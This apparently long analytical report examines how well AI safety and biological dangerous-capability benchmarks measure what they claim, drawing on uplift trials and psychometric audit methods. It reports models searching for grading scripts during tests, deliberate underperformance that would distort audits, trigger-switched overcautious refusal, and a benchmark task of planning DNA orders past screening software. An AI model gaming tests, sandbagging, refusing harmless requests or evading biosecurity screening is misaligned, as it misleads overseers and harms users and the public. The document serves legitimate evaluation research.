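Statistical coherence is a poor guide to how benchmarks should be weighted in an average. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how well 25 items could recover the ranking of models by their average score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. The 25-item ranking correlated with the full ranking at 0.79. The correlation rose to 0.96 when they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores, so that refusing more requests raised all three scores. But the reversed average rewards models for refusing harmless requests, which hardly anyone wants. The original average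 is less coherent, but it is the one needed by users who want a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

Better weights would reflect how often each kind of request occurs and how much harm a bad answer would do. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished levels of severity.

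The paper illustrates the effect of request frequency with Claude 3 Haiku, which refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a sample of real conversations, self-harm requests made up 0.05% and sexual content requests 5.93%. Multiplying each frequency by the share of requests not refused gives about one unsafe answer in 91,000 queries for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content. The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, apparently because of an arithmetic error. The self-harm answers might still matter more if they did far more damage.

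A composite score is easiest to defend when its designers say which harms it covers and why they chose each weight. They can then check the score against outcomes such as reported incidents, even if its parts don't correlate. HarmBench gives no such justification for the weights in its average, and the response data are evidence against treating that average as a measure of a single tendency to refuse.

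## What dangerous-capability items have been shown to require

A response matrix can show that some items don't measure the same skill, but not which skill they require. Researchers can learn more by altering an item, such as by hiding the question, and testing whether AI models still answer correctly. They can also check whether high scores correlate with success at the real task. Much of this evidence about dangerous-capability benchmarks comes from biology.

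### Claimed skills

SecureBio helped write the first five tests in the table below. ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a set of tests for AI research assistants. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

| Test | Claimed skill | Origin of the items | What a score does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Practical virology and troubleshooting | Virologists wrote and reviewed them | Success in a laboratory, or benefit to a user |
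| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | Laboratory knowledge about pathogens of concern | Specialists wrote and checked them | How one expert would do on the whole test |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | Routine laboratory knowledge | PhD-level specialists wrote and reviewed them | Ability to plan or carry out experiments |
| World-Class Biology | Advanced problem-solving | Research scenarios, with marking schemes by experts | Success in a laboratory, or benefit to a user |
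| ABC-Bench, fragment design | Dividing a DNA sequence into pieces that can be rejoined | Ten sequences, marked by four automatic checks | Whether the pieces would join in a laboratory |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory instructions | Writers put errors into published protocols | Whether a model would find errors that occur in practice |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge | Multiple-choice questions, many based on research papers | Whether a model with a low score lacks the knowledge |

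Reflection AI states the limits of the first five tests. The limit for WMDP comes from a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The review also warns that AI models can solve some benchmarks made of genetic sequences by using simple statistics, such as a sequence's length, without the biological understanding the benchmarks are supposed to test.

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviews the tests that eight AI developers used. Ho and Berg consider VCT much more informative than LAB-Bench or WMDP because its questions target practical knowledge that is hard to find online. Many WMDP items seemed to them like science quiz questions, perhaps because WMDP's creators designed it for research on making AI models forget hazardous information. They also doubt that ProtocolQA's artificial errors resemble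 real ones, and note that a malicious user could look up the correct protocol.

Expert reviewers can confirm that an answer is right and that the topic matters. They may find it harder to tell which skill the item requires, because a virologist usually has both textbook knowledge and laboratory experience and may not know which led to the answer.

The scoring rule also affects what a score means. Each VCT question lists four to ten statements, and a test-taker must mark every one correctly to get any credit. Random guessing would get a five-statement question right about 3% of the time, so eliminating one or two bad options helps much less than on an ordinary multiple-choice test. The rule also makes differences in accuracy look larger. If every question had five statements and the judgements were independent, the experts' score of 21.1% would mean they judged 73% of statements correctly,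 and Beam's 52% would mean it judged 88% correctly.

### Hiding the question

A multiple-choice item should be impossible to answer without its question. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) tested this on WMDP's biology items with a small Google model, Gemma 2B. Small models often favour one position, such as the first, so the researchers presented the four options in all 24 orders. The model answered 172 items correctly in every order. With the question hidden, it answered 39 of the 172 (23%) correctly in every order, and 72 (42%) in at least 20 of the 24.

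The options contain some obvious clues. The longest option is correct in 42% of the items, compared with the 25% expected if length didn't matter. Options such as "All of the above" are also usually correct, and Gemma tended to choose them whatever the other options were.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with three larger models and all 1,273 biology items. Without seeing the questions, the models chose the right option 50% to 55% of the time. All three were right on 405 items, or 32% of the test. If each model's correct answers had been spread randomly across the items, all three would have been right on only about 180, so different models tend to be able to answer the same items from the options alone. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain this, because one of the three models was trained on data from before WMDP's release.

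Another result from the same study is evidence that at least some of these 405 items require biology. The researchers trained several models from scratch, some of them on data from which they had removed text about dangerous biology, using either a looser or a stricter filter.

| Training data | All items | The 405 items | The other 868 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 53% | 73% | 43% |
| Weaker filter | 41% | 57% | 34% |
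| Stricter filter | 40% | 49% | 35% |

The stricter filter lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points on the 405 items and by 9 points on the rest. Removing biology texts should have made little difference if the 405 items required only test-taking skill, so the models probably used biological knowledge on many of these items when they had it. Someone who knows the subject can sometimes recognise the only true statement among four without seeing the question.

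However, the strictly filtered model still answered 49% of the 405 items correctly, about twice the rate of random guessing. A model can apparently solve many of the items with either biological knowledge or good guesswork, much as in the DINO model described earlier, where any one of the listed skills is enough. A high score on such items is therefore weak evidence of hazardous knowledge, while a low score is fairly good evidence that a model lacks it, as long as the model performs as well as it can.

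The evidence from cybersecurity is thinner. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 WMDP items on cyberattack after training a model to forget the subject. An attack designed to undo the forgetting raised accuracy on 21 of the items. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of those 21 but in only one of the other seven. One question asks about a setting in a software-testing tool, and the setting's name nearly reveals the answer. The attack may therefore have restored the model's ability to guess as well as its knowledge, but with so few items, the difference in answer length could easily be chance.

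Many newer cyber tests ask an AI agent to break into a practice system, so there are no answer options to compare. An agent might still succeed by an unintended route, such as finding the solution in a file. In ABC-Bench's biology tasks, which also give agents a computer, Reflection AI noticed that Beam and two other models searched for grading scripts or other information about the test. The models found nothing useful, so their scores reflect the intended work. But because models do search this way, evaluators need to read the transcripts before they treat a success as evidence of a skill.

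### Changing the answer format

*Deep Ignorance* also reversed the first experiment by showing models the question without the options. The researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each of the four answers and counted the most probable as its choice. In this format the unfiltered model scored 36%, while the strictly filtered model scored 24%, no better than chance. The filtered model had scored 35% on the 868 items that seemed free of shortcuts, so comparing the options probably helped it even there.

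The two scores aren't fully comparable because the researchers had to leave out 197 items that make no sense without their options, such as those asking which of the following is best, and they kept items from the group of 405. This format can also underestimate knowledge, because a model may have learned an answer but predict different wording.

Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions doesn't seem to explain the filtered models' lower scores. When the researchers gave an unfiltered and a filtered model extra training on almost 100,000 multiple-choice texts from other subjects, both models' scores rose by about two percentage points.

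Formatting details can also affect what an item measures. The instructions for VCT, HPCT and MBCT contained a placeholder that began with a dollar sign. Some models copied the sign into their answers, which made the scoring program treat those answers as missing. Reflection AI removed the signs before scoring. Otherwise the tests would also have measured whether a model could guess what the placeholder meant, a skill that virologists would not have listed in the Q-matrix.

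In ABC-Bench's other task, agents plan how to get DNA orders past the software that screens for dangerous sequences, and a jury of three AI models marks the plans. Reflection AI found that the scores depended largely on whether a plan used one of the strategies in the jury's marking scheme. Beam often proposed something else and got little or no credit. Its plans may have been bad, but the low scores aren't clear evidence of that, because nobody ordered or assembled any DNA.

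Refusals can lower scores too, as they did on WMDP. On World-Class Biology, Beam scored 37.9% overall and 39.8% on the questions it didn't refuse. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied an unreleased version of the model without its biological safeguards. This is better than leaving out refused questions because it separates ability from willingness on the same questions.

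Of VCT's 279 questions, 172 include an image, often because a troubleshooter needs to see what went wrong. An evaluator could hide the images and check whether models still answer correctly. Reflection AI instead dropped all 172 questions, and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* likewise used only text questions. Dropping the questions makes the test easier to run on models that can't read images, but it doesn't show whether the questions need the images. It also removes most of the items that might test the visual side of laboratory work.

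### Hints and internet search

Giving an AI agent extra help can show which skill it lacked. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to LAB-Bench, tests agents on 20 decisions taken from the records of real laboratories. The agent sees what the scientists knew at the time and must choose the next experiment. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge.

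These tasks therefore seem to require at least two skills: knowing the science and working out which part of it matters. The tasks concern ordinary drug discovery and genomics, and each agent tried each one only once. But the result may also apply to VCT, whose questions describe a problem and list possible explanations. This gives the model a hint, so it could do well on VCT and still fail to notice the same problem in a large set of laboratory notes.

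In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) varied the help people received. Ten people without a scientific background answered questions from several tests, alternating between internet access alone and internet access plus AI models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, worked on longer tasks with or without AI. Experts answered some of the same tests with internet access but no AI.

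| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| HPCT | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| MBCT | Lower than with AI | 25% | 33% |
| ABC-Bench, fragment design | 17% | 78% | Not reported |
| Long-Form Virology | 58% | 53% | Not reported |

Novices with only a search engine scored 5% on VCT, not much better than guessing. Experts with the same search engine scored four times as high. This is good evidence that VCT questions require something virologists have and novices can't quickly look up.

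The experts' higher scores are much weaker evidence that the items require laboratory experience in particular. The experts had both textbook knowledge and experience, and the novices had neither, so experts should score higher under either mapping. Separating the two skills would require people who have studied virology thoroughly but never worked in a laboratory, which is one of the missing skill profiles described earlier. AI models are the closest available substitute, and their high scores suggest, as they did on OpenAI's troubleshooting questions, that the answers can be found without hands-on experience.

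Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI may be lowering a historical barrier to biological weapons, which includes tacit knowledge, or know-how that is hard to put into words. The same scores could also mean that many of the items never required tacit knowledge. If ten people with backgrounds in subjects like English and philosophy can beat virologists by consulting a chatbot, the knowledge they needed must be the kind that can be written down. Zhang and colleagues could still be right about dangerous work if real troubleshooting also depends mostly on knowledge of this kind.

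Long-Form Virology was the only one of the eight task sets on which AI access didn't help. Participants in both groups received the main scientific paper on the method they had to use, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the advantage. If they are right, AI models mostly help people find information on this kind of task, and a version without the paper would require a search skill that this version doesn't. The researchers didn't run that version. They also left out part of the instructions by accident, and some models refused to help, so the comparison is only suggestive.

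### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices do physical laboratory work. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on harmless tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They chose AI models that did well on VCT, ProtocolQA and a similar test of DNA assembly, and switched off the models' safety filters.

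The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The difference was far from statistically significant, but with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

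More detailed results favoured the AI group somewhat. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group (p = 0.059). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis the researchers added after seeing the data estimated that AI access made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Mid-2025 models therefore probably helped a little, and a very large benefit is unlikely. Active Site, which ran the trial, interprets the results the same way in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

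The trial also tested specialists' expectation that cell culture would be difficult because people traditionally learn sterile technique and the visual signs of healthy cells from a mentor. More than half of the novices with only the internet succeeded. Experts can evidently overestimate how much hands-on teaching a laboratory task requires, and they may do the same when they label test questions.

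### Which step went wrong

Even a physical task can be labeled with the wrong skill. In the DNA assembly task, participants had to choose the right fragments from a collection, choose a method for joining them, and then do the work by hand. According to the original analysis, of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 56 requested the correct ones. Only 12 produced the right DNA, so most of them appeared to have failed for lack of manual skill.

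Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this against the participants' notebooks and chat logs. Many people had requested the correct fragments along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Here is the new count:

| Stage | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right fragments in their last attempt | 33 |
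| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Produced the right DNA | 12 |

The success rate at the manual step rises from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29) if we count only people who chose the right fragments. The higher rate may be too optimistic for novices in general, since these people were probably more careful than the rest. But about half of the people who requested materials made a mistake they could have avoided at a desk, and the AI models had often given them bad advice about it.

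The trial provides some evidence against the benchmark labels. The tests used to select these models are meant to cover problems like choosing DNA fragments, yet the models often got this wrong. Hong and colleagues report that the models also frequently suggested incorrect sequences and reagents. Either the test items were easier than the real problem, or the models needed the clear, complete descriptions that test questions provide. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models did much worse with badly written prompts. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger benefit.

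### Reading the gap between scores and results

A large improvement in knowledge can have little effect on a final outcome that depends on many steps. Suppose an AI model's good advice raises the chance of choosing the right fragments from 50% to 90%, the manual step succeeds 40% of the time, and two further tasks each succeed 40% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing everything rises from 3.2% to 5.8%. With 76 people in each group, that means about two successes without the advice and four with it. The trial would probably find no significant difference, even though the advice prevented most of the errors at the first step.

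The gap between high test scores and weak laboratory results could have several causes, and only some of them suggest that the items measure the wrong skill.

| Possible cause | Evidence | What it implies about the items |
|---|---|---|
| The work requires manual or visual skill | Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource | "Wet lab capabilities" is too broad a label |
| Novices describe their problems badly | The 2025 models did much worse with poor prompts | The items omit a difficulty of real use, but may still measure knowledge |
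| Novices don't use good advice | Novices with AI often scored lower than AI models alone | Little, because the items test the model and not its user |
| The models lack the skill | They often recommended the wrong fragments | The labels or the scores are misleading |
| The trial was too small | Only nine people completed the core tasks | Nothing |

The third row relies on the study by Zhang and colleagues. On LAB-Bench, for example, the best AI model scored 61% alone and novices with AI scored 42%. Effort doesn't seem to explain much of the gap in the laboratory trial, since people who used the AI models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. However, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, so many of them may have missed help the models could have given.

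Hong and colleagues stress the difference between experts and novices. Experts write VCT questions in technical language and can judge whether the reply makes sense, but a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. A high VCT score could therefore be a fair measure of how well a model would assist a virologist but a poor one for a beginner.

A later trial by Reflection AI found a similar gap with 2026 models, though it involved no laboratory work. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Both models had scored at least 50% on VCT and 60% on HPCT, which was at least about twice the experts' scores. Yet 17 of the 20 plans scored zero, and one Kimi user earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points.

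This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a high HPCT score means a model can guide a novice through such work. But the participants had little time, the marking scheme was demanding, and there was no group without AI for comparison. One Kimi user did much better than the rest, which also suggests the model could provide more help than most participants got from it. With only two groups of ten, though, we can't tell whether that result came from skill or luck.

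### Replies from benchmark authors

In *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, SecureBio accepts much of the criticism that its tests don't measure what people care about, calling the link between test scores and potential harm "poorly understood". It ranks tests as evidence above purely theoretical arguments and below laboratory trials. It defends them mainly because they are cheap, easy to repeat for every new model, and useful for ruling out a capability. A model that does badly despite serious attempts to get good answers probably lacks the knowledge.

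Ho and Berg largely agree with the last point, as they think low scores are reassuring and high scores are ambiguous. This asymmetry makes sense if the items require some but not all of the skills a dangerous project needs. It also means that the tests become less useful as models improve, because fewer models score low. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, applied item response theory to such tests and found that many tasks no longer provide useful information. The remaining differences between models come from a smaller set of hard tasks, which the researchers consider more relevant to real risks. That relevance is still a theoretical judgement and needs the same checking as any other skill label.

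Building a good benchmark can cost as much as running a trial, which weakens the argument from cost. SecureBio contrasts benchmarks that cost tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars with trials that cost millions. But METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, VCT at about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench at $2.9 million. Evaluators can still reuse a benchmark on the next model for much less. The trial also took a team of four over a year, and developers had replaced most of the models it tested by the time the results appeared.

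SecureBio suggests combining the two kinds of evidence. Researchers would read the transcripts of a laboratory trial, find the points where AI advice helped or misled people, and write test items about those points. If models that do better on the new items also help people more in later trials, the items could replace some of those trials. SecureBio calls such measures "correlates of uplift", by analogy with the blood tests that medical researchers use to estimate whether a vaccine will work.

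The fragment-choice problem would be an obvious place to start because researchers already know the right answer, what the 2025 models advised, and how many people got it wrong. They could give the problem to newer models twice, once in an expert's words and once in the novices' own, to see how much of the skill depends on who is asking.

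## What an audit of a dangerous-capability benchmark would need

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a Q-matrix validation of a biology, cyberattack or AI-research benchmark. The closest work is by Liu and colleagues, who used AI models' answers to revise a Q-matrix for mathematics problems, and by Ellison and colleagues, who applied item response theory to biology tests. The audit described here is therefore an extrapolation from school tests and general AI benchmarks. With existing data, an auditor could probably compare a few rival Q-matrices but not correct a whole one entry by entry.

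Suppose a virology benchmark has 100 pass/fail items, and its designer says they require three skills:

| Items | Skills the designer lists |
|---|---|
| 1–30 | Textbook knowledge |
| 31–70 | Troubleshooting |
| 71–90 | Planning experiments |
| 91–100 | All three |

### Writing rival tables

The auditor writes down other plausible mappings before looking at any responses. For items 31–70 there are at least three. The items might require only textbook knowledge, both textbook knowledge and troubleshooting, or either skill alone might be enough.

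To find rival tables, an auditor can ask some experts which skills a virologist would use, and others for the easiest way to reach the answer, including by eliminating options. Language models can also draft tables. Fan and colleagues found that these drafts vary a lot, which is a drawback in a final table but useful when looking for alternatives. BenchMIRT, a tool from the research institute Ai2, could suggest more. It uses AI models' answers to estimate which capabilities are most closely associated with solving each item, so the auditor should run it on a separate set of responses.

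### Making the tables distinguishable

The designer's table meets the identifiability conditions for the DINA model. The first two rival tables don't, because neither has an item that requires only troubleshooting.

The auditor could fix this by replacing ten of the 40 disputed items with questions that state every fact a solver needs, leaving only the diagnosis. If experts agree that these ten require only troubleshooting, they can serve as anchors under every mapping. G-DINA could work without single-skill items, but it has more values to estimate, and few AI models are available to test.

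### Collecting responses

Assume a slip rate of 10% and a guess rate of 20%. The four mappings then predict these success rates on each of the 30 items still in dispute:

| Test-taker has | Troubleshooting required | Textbook knowledge required | Both required | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither skill | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Textbook knowledge only | 20% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Troubleshooting only | 90% | 20% | 20% | 90% |
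| Both skills | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Test-takers with both skills or neither provide no evidence about which mapping is right. If 72 of an auditor's 80 AI models have both skills or neither, only the other eight are useful, perhaps four with only the first skill and four with only the second.

Eight models could be enough under good conditions. Suppose an item requires both skills. Only answers from the four models that can troubleshoot but lack textbook knowledge can show that the designer's row is wrong. If the auditor knows their profiles and they answer independently, their answers will typically favour the correct row by about 230 to 1. The ratio falls to about 4 to 1 if the four are near-copies of one model, because they then count as little more than one, or if they are independent but the slip and guess rates are both 30%.

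Deliberate underperformance would especially damage this audit. An AI model that failed troubleshooting questions on purpose would look like one of the rare models with only textbook knowledge, and a single such model could account for a quarter of the evidence from that group. In tests with models told to be overcautious, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues detected 97% of the runs in which a trigger phrase switched that behaviour on. They expect models trained to vary their behaviour to be harder to detect.

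### Testing the entries

The simulations of correction methods described earlier used at least 250 test-takers, and at that size the methods often made tables worse when items were weak. With 80 AI models, it would be safer to compare the mappings written in advance than to have software search all seven possible rows for every item.

*Model or Scaffold?* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, passes on the advice to simulate data from one's own fitted model and check whether the analysis can recover the right values. The auditor would simulate 80 AI models with the same family relationships as the real ones under each of the four mappings, and run the full analysis each time. If the analysis picked the right mapping in only half of the simulations, the auditor would have little reason to trust its flags on the real data. The auditor should also fix the analysis and the rule for flagging an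 item before seeing the real responses.

### Blind expert review

Suppose the analysis flags 12 of the 30 disputed items. The auditor mixes them with unflagged items and asks virologists to list the skills each one requires, without telling them which items are flagged or what the designer's table lists. People who know that software has flagged an entry may look harder for a reason to change it. Coders usually do have this information. Those who worked on the *Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic*, for example, knew which changes the DINA model had suggested.

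Blind review also tests the flags. For example, the experts might disagree with the designer on six of 12 flagged items and three of 24 unflagged ones. If the flags were unrelated to the disagreements, a difference at least this large in that direction would occur about 2% of the time. If the experts disagree equally often on both kinds of item, the flags are probably noise, or the experts share the designer's mistake.

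The auditor should also report how well the experts agreed before discussing the items. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, recommends Fleiss' kappa when three or more experts all give yes-or-no judgements, and Krippendorff's alpha if some judgements are missing. Caban proposes an alpha of at least 0.80 for scoring that decides whether a system may be deployed. That threshold is for scoring AI systems' work, but a skill label that affects the same decision seems to deserve a similar standard. Agreement among the seven experts who coded the English reading test was well below that level before their discussion, so a virology panel could easily fall short.

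### Altering the items

The last step is an experiment in which the auditor writes two new versions of each disputed item. The first replaces the real virus with an invented one with unfamiliar properties, so textbook knowledge no longer helps. The second uses the same virus but states the relevant facts about it, so solvers don't need to know them already.

The auditor gives the first version to strong AI models that have both skills, and the second to weak ones that have neither. With the same slip and guess rates as before, the predicted success rates are:

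| What the original item requires | Strong models, no facts given | Weak models, facts given |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting | 90% | 20% |
| Textbook knowledge | 20% | 90% |
| Both | 20% | 20% |
| Either | 90% | 90% |

Each mapping predicts a different pair of results. The experiment doesn't need AI models that are strong in one skill and weak in the other, because hiding the facts makes a strong model behave as if it could only troubleshoot, and supplying them gives a weak model the textbook knowledge it lacks.

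This depends on the new versions changing nothing else. A weak model might not understand the stated facts, which would make an item that requires only textbook knowledge look as if it also required troubleshooting. A strong model might guess the invented virus's properties from similar real ones. The ten anchor items offer a partial check, because strong models should still solve them and weak models should still fail them when an invented virus replaces the real one. Rewriting only the 12 flagged items would take 24 new questions, which is a modest amount of work compared with building a benchmark.

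### Too few informative models

Item-level estimates from small sets of AI models are often unstable. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran simulations under 18,000 conditions, using item values and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks. The estimation methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities weren't normally distributed. *Model or Scaffold?* cites the same researchers' warning that 30 test-takers are too few to recover item values well.

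*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) ran into this problem with Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions. The researchers wanted to test whether its eight subject labels corresponded to distinct abilities, but they had only 29 AI models for 428 items. Those items form more than 91,000 pairs, and the matrix of their correlations was too defective for a confirmatory factor analysis.

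Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' estimates were unstable at first, even with up to 192 AI models. They split the models into two halves, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and estimated the same items again in the other. The items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. If an item perfectly separates a small group of models, its best-fitting discrimination is infinite, so the top items in any small sample rank there partly by chance. Adding prior assumptions that pull back extreme values raised the figures to 68% and 76%. An auditor who picks the most suspicious items using one set of models should expect a similar drop when testing them on another.

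There is some evidence on the other side. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated item difficulty from just 12 AI models and found that the estimates barely changed when any one model was left out. But any two of those estimates share most of their data. Difficulty is also much easier to estimate than a skill requirement, because every AI model's answer is evidence of how hard an item is, whereas only a few answers are evidence of whether it requires troubleshooting.

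Adding more AI models helps only if they are of the right strength, because items that every model passes or fails provide no evidence about skills. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters answered questions from PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. On 62% of the items, the fitted success rate didn't rise at all from the weakest model to the strongest. The hardest dangerous-capability items probably also fail to separate older models, and the easier ones no longer separate the newest.

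### Models that are related

Related AI models make the effective sample smaller still. Survey researchers use a simple formula for groups of similar respondents:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of respondents, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between members of the same group. If the 80 AI models come from eight developers with ten models each, and the correlation is 0.3, the effective sample is about 22. The formula is for averages, and 0.3 is only a guess, but the example shows that correlation within groups can make the effective sample much smaller than the number of models.

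Preston Botter's article *Large language model benchmarks as measurement systems* (2026) lists eight open problems in applying psychometrics to AI benchmarks. Botter also worked on the HarmBench audit. Stewart and colleagues cite three of the problems to explain why they kept their methods simple.

Two of these concern whether an analyst can recover item values when the AI models are few and related and some score levels are rare. Good predictions of held-out answers aren't enough to show that the values are right. The HarmBench responses had scores on a five-point scale, but the researchers reduced them to pass or fail because a model of all the score levels would have had more values to estimate from the same 81 AI models. They point out that the simpler analysis still has this problem. Biology tests that give partial credit may be harder to audit than pass/fail tests because they also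 require estimating more values.

The third problem is comparing small groups of related models. With 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, the researchers could not confidently estimate item values separately for each developer or choose items that work the same way for both. An auditor would have the same difficulty checking whether the ten anchor items require the same skill from every developer's models. Most dangerous-capability tests have data from even fewer models.

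### More answers from the same models

The cheapest remedy is to give each AI model the same item many times. Hu and colleagues collected 20 responses per item from each model, which is enough that a model that solves an item 90% of the time will almost never look like one that solves it 20% of the time.

Hu and colleagues note that repeated sampling doesn't widen the range of models. If four AI models with a rare skill profile each answer an item 20 times, the audit has 80 answers but still only four models. Repetition may not reduce the noise much either, because a model that happens to have memorised one fact may answer correctly all 20 times.

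Their results also show how much an item analysis can depend on the choice of AI models. They flagged items on which success rates fell significantly as the models' overall performance rose. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they flagged 4% of the items when they used six Qwen2.5 models and 28% when they used six models from several families. A wrong answer key can cause this pattern, but so can an omitted skill that a generally weaker model happens to have. Models from several families may therefore be better for finding omitted skills, though they produce more flags to check.

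### Models with engineered skills

Training experiments like those *SkillEval* suggests could supply the missing profiles. To test the disputed virology items, researchers would make four versions of one open-weight model: one with both textbook knowledge and troubleshooting skill, one with neither, and one with each alone. Doing this with five base models would give 20 test-takers, including five that can troubleshoot without textbook knowledge. The close relation between versions of the same base model is an advantage here because they would ideally differ only in the two skills.

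The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* show that removing knowledge is feasible, and it is safer than training a model to be better at dangerous work. Removing one skill without damaging another is difficult, since a model that has never read about viruses may also be worse at diagnosing failed cultures. The researchers could use the anchor items to check for such damage, but the check would fail if the experts were wrong about the anchors. Small trained models may also solve problems differently from the frontier models that the benchmark is meant to test.

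Some alternatives need no retraining. Hu and colleagues describe an earlier method, Benchmark Profiling, which disables selected parameters in a model to identify which abilities contribute to its benchmark performance. This requires access to the model's weights. In tests of AI agents that use tools, auditors could vary the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. *Model or Scaffold?* cites a study of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, in which changing the scaffold changed the same model's score by up to 30 percentage points. An agent with a search engine can look up textbook facts it doesn't know, so testing it with and without one might help separate the ability to recall facts from the ability to find them.

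### Human test-takers

People who are strong in one skill and weak in another may be easier to find than AI models with such mixed profiles. A theoretical virologist may know the textbooks but have little laboratory experience, and a technician from another field may be good at troubleshooting but know little about viruses. People can also explain how they reached an answer, and researchers can check their experience without relying on the benchmark.

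Existing human data may be enough to compare average scores, but they are too sparse to work out which skills an item requires. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a baseline of 12 PhD experts for the 52 troubleshooting questions that OpenAI uses. In Zhang and colleagues' study of novices, apparently two participants answered each of the 40 questions in the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test.

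Even with a larger human sample, the mapping might not apply to AI models. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) says there is enough evidence that people and AI systems make correlated errors, given a good measure of difficulty. This is some reason to expect human data to help, but an item can be hard for people and AI models for different reasons, such as a person's lack of practice and a model's trouble with a long description. An auditor could test people to find out which skills an item requires of them, then repeat the altered-item experiment with AI models to see whether it requires the same skills of them.

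### Releasing item-level data

The responses an audit needs often exist already, because every benchmark run produces them, but developers usually publish only total scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that they also release each item, the test conditions, the model's response and its score in a common format, where law and ethics allow. The paper's OpenEval repository contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 AI models to over 160,000 items. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) cites a similar project, Every Eval Ever.

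A common format would prevent some basic errors. The 2025 paper on open-weight models used 101 text-only questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, while Reflection AI used 107 from the July 2026 release. Anyone combining the two sets of results would need to know which questions had changed.

The small number of AI models would still be a problem. OpenEval has about 67 responses per item on average, and between 11 and 252 models per dataset. Pooling every developer's results might bring a biology benchmark up to the 80 models in the example, but many of them would be related.

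Publishing the items could also ruin the test, because future AI models may train on them. The proposal describes this risk as manageable and less harmful than relying on poorly validated scores. That seems reasonable for school mathematics. But dangerous-capability questions, and especially their correct answers, could also help someone do harm, so the case for full release is much weaker.

A partial release would allow much of the audit. Developers could publish the response matrix and the Q-matrix, with items identified by number and their text withheld. Outsiders could then check identifiability, compare the designer's Q-matrix with shuffled ones, and see which items behave unlike the rest of their group. Without the item text, they couldn't propose well-informed alternatives to the Q-matrix, review flagged items or write altered versions, so a small group of vetted experts with access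 to the full text would have to do that work. A government institute that already tests unreleased AI models could host them.

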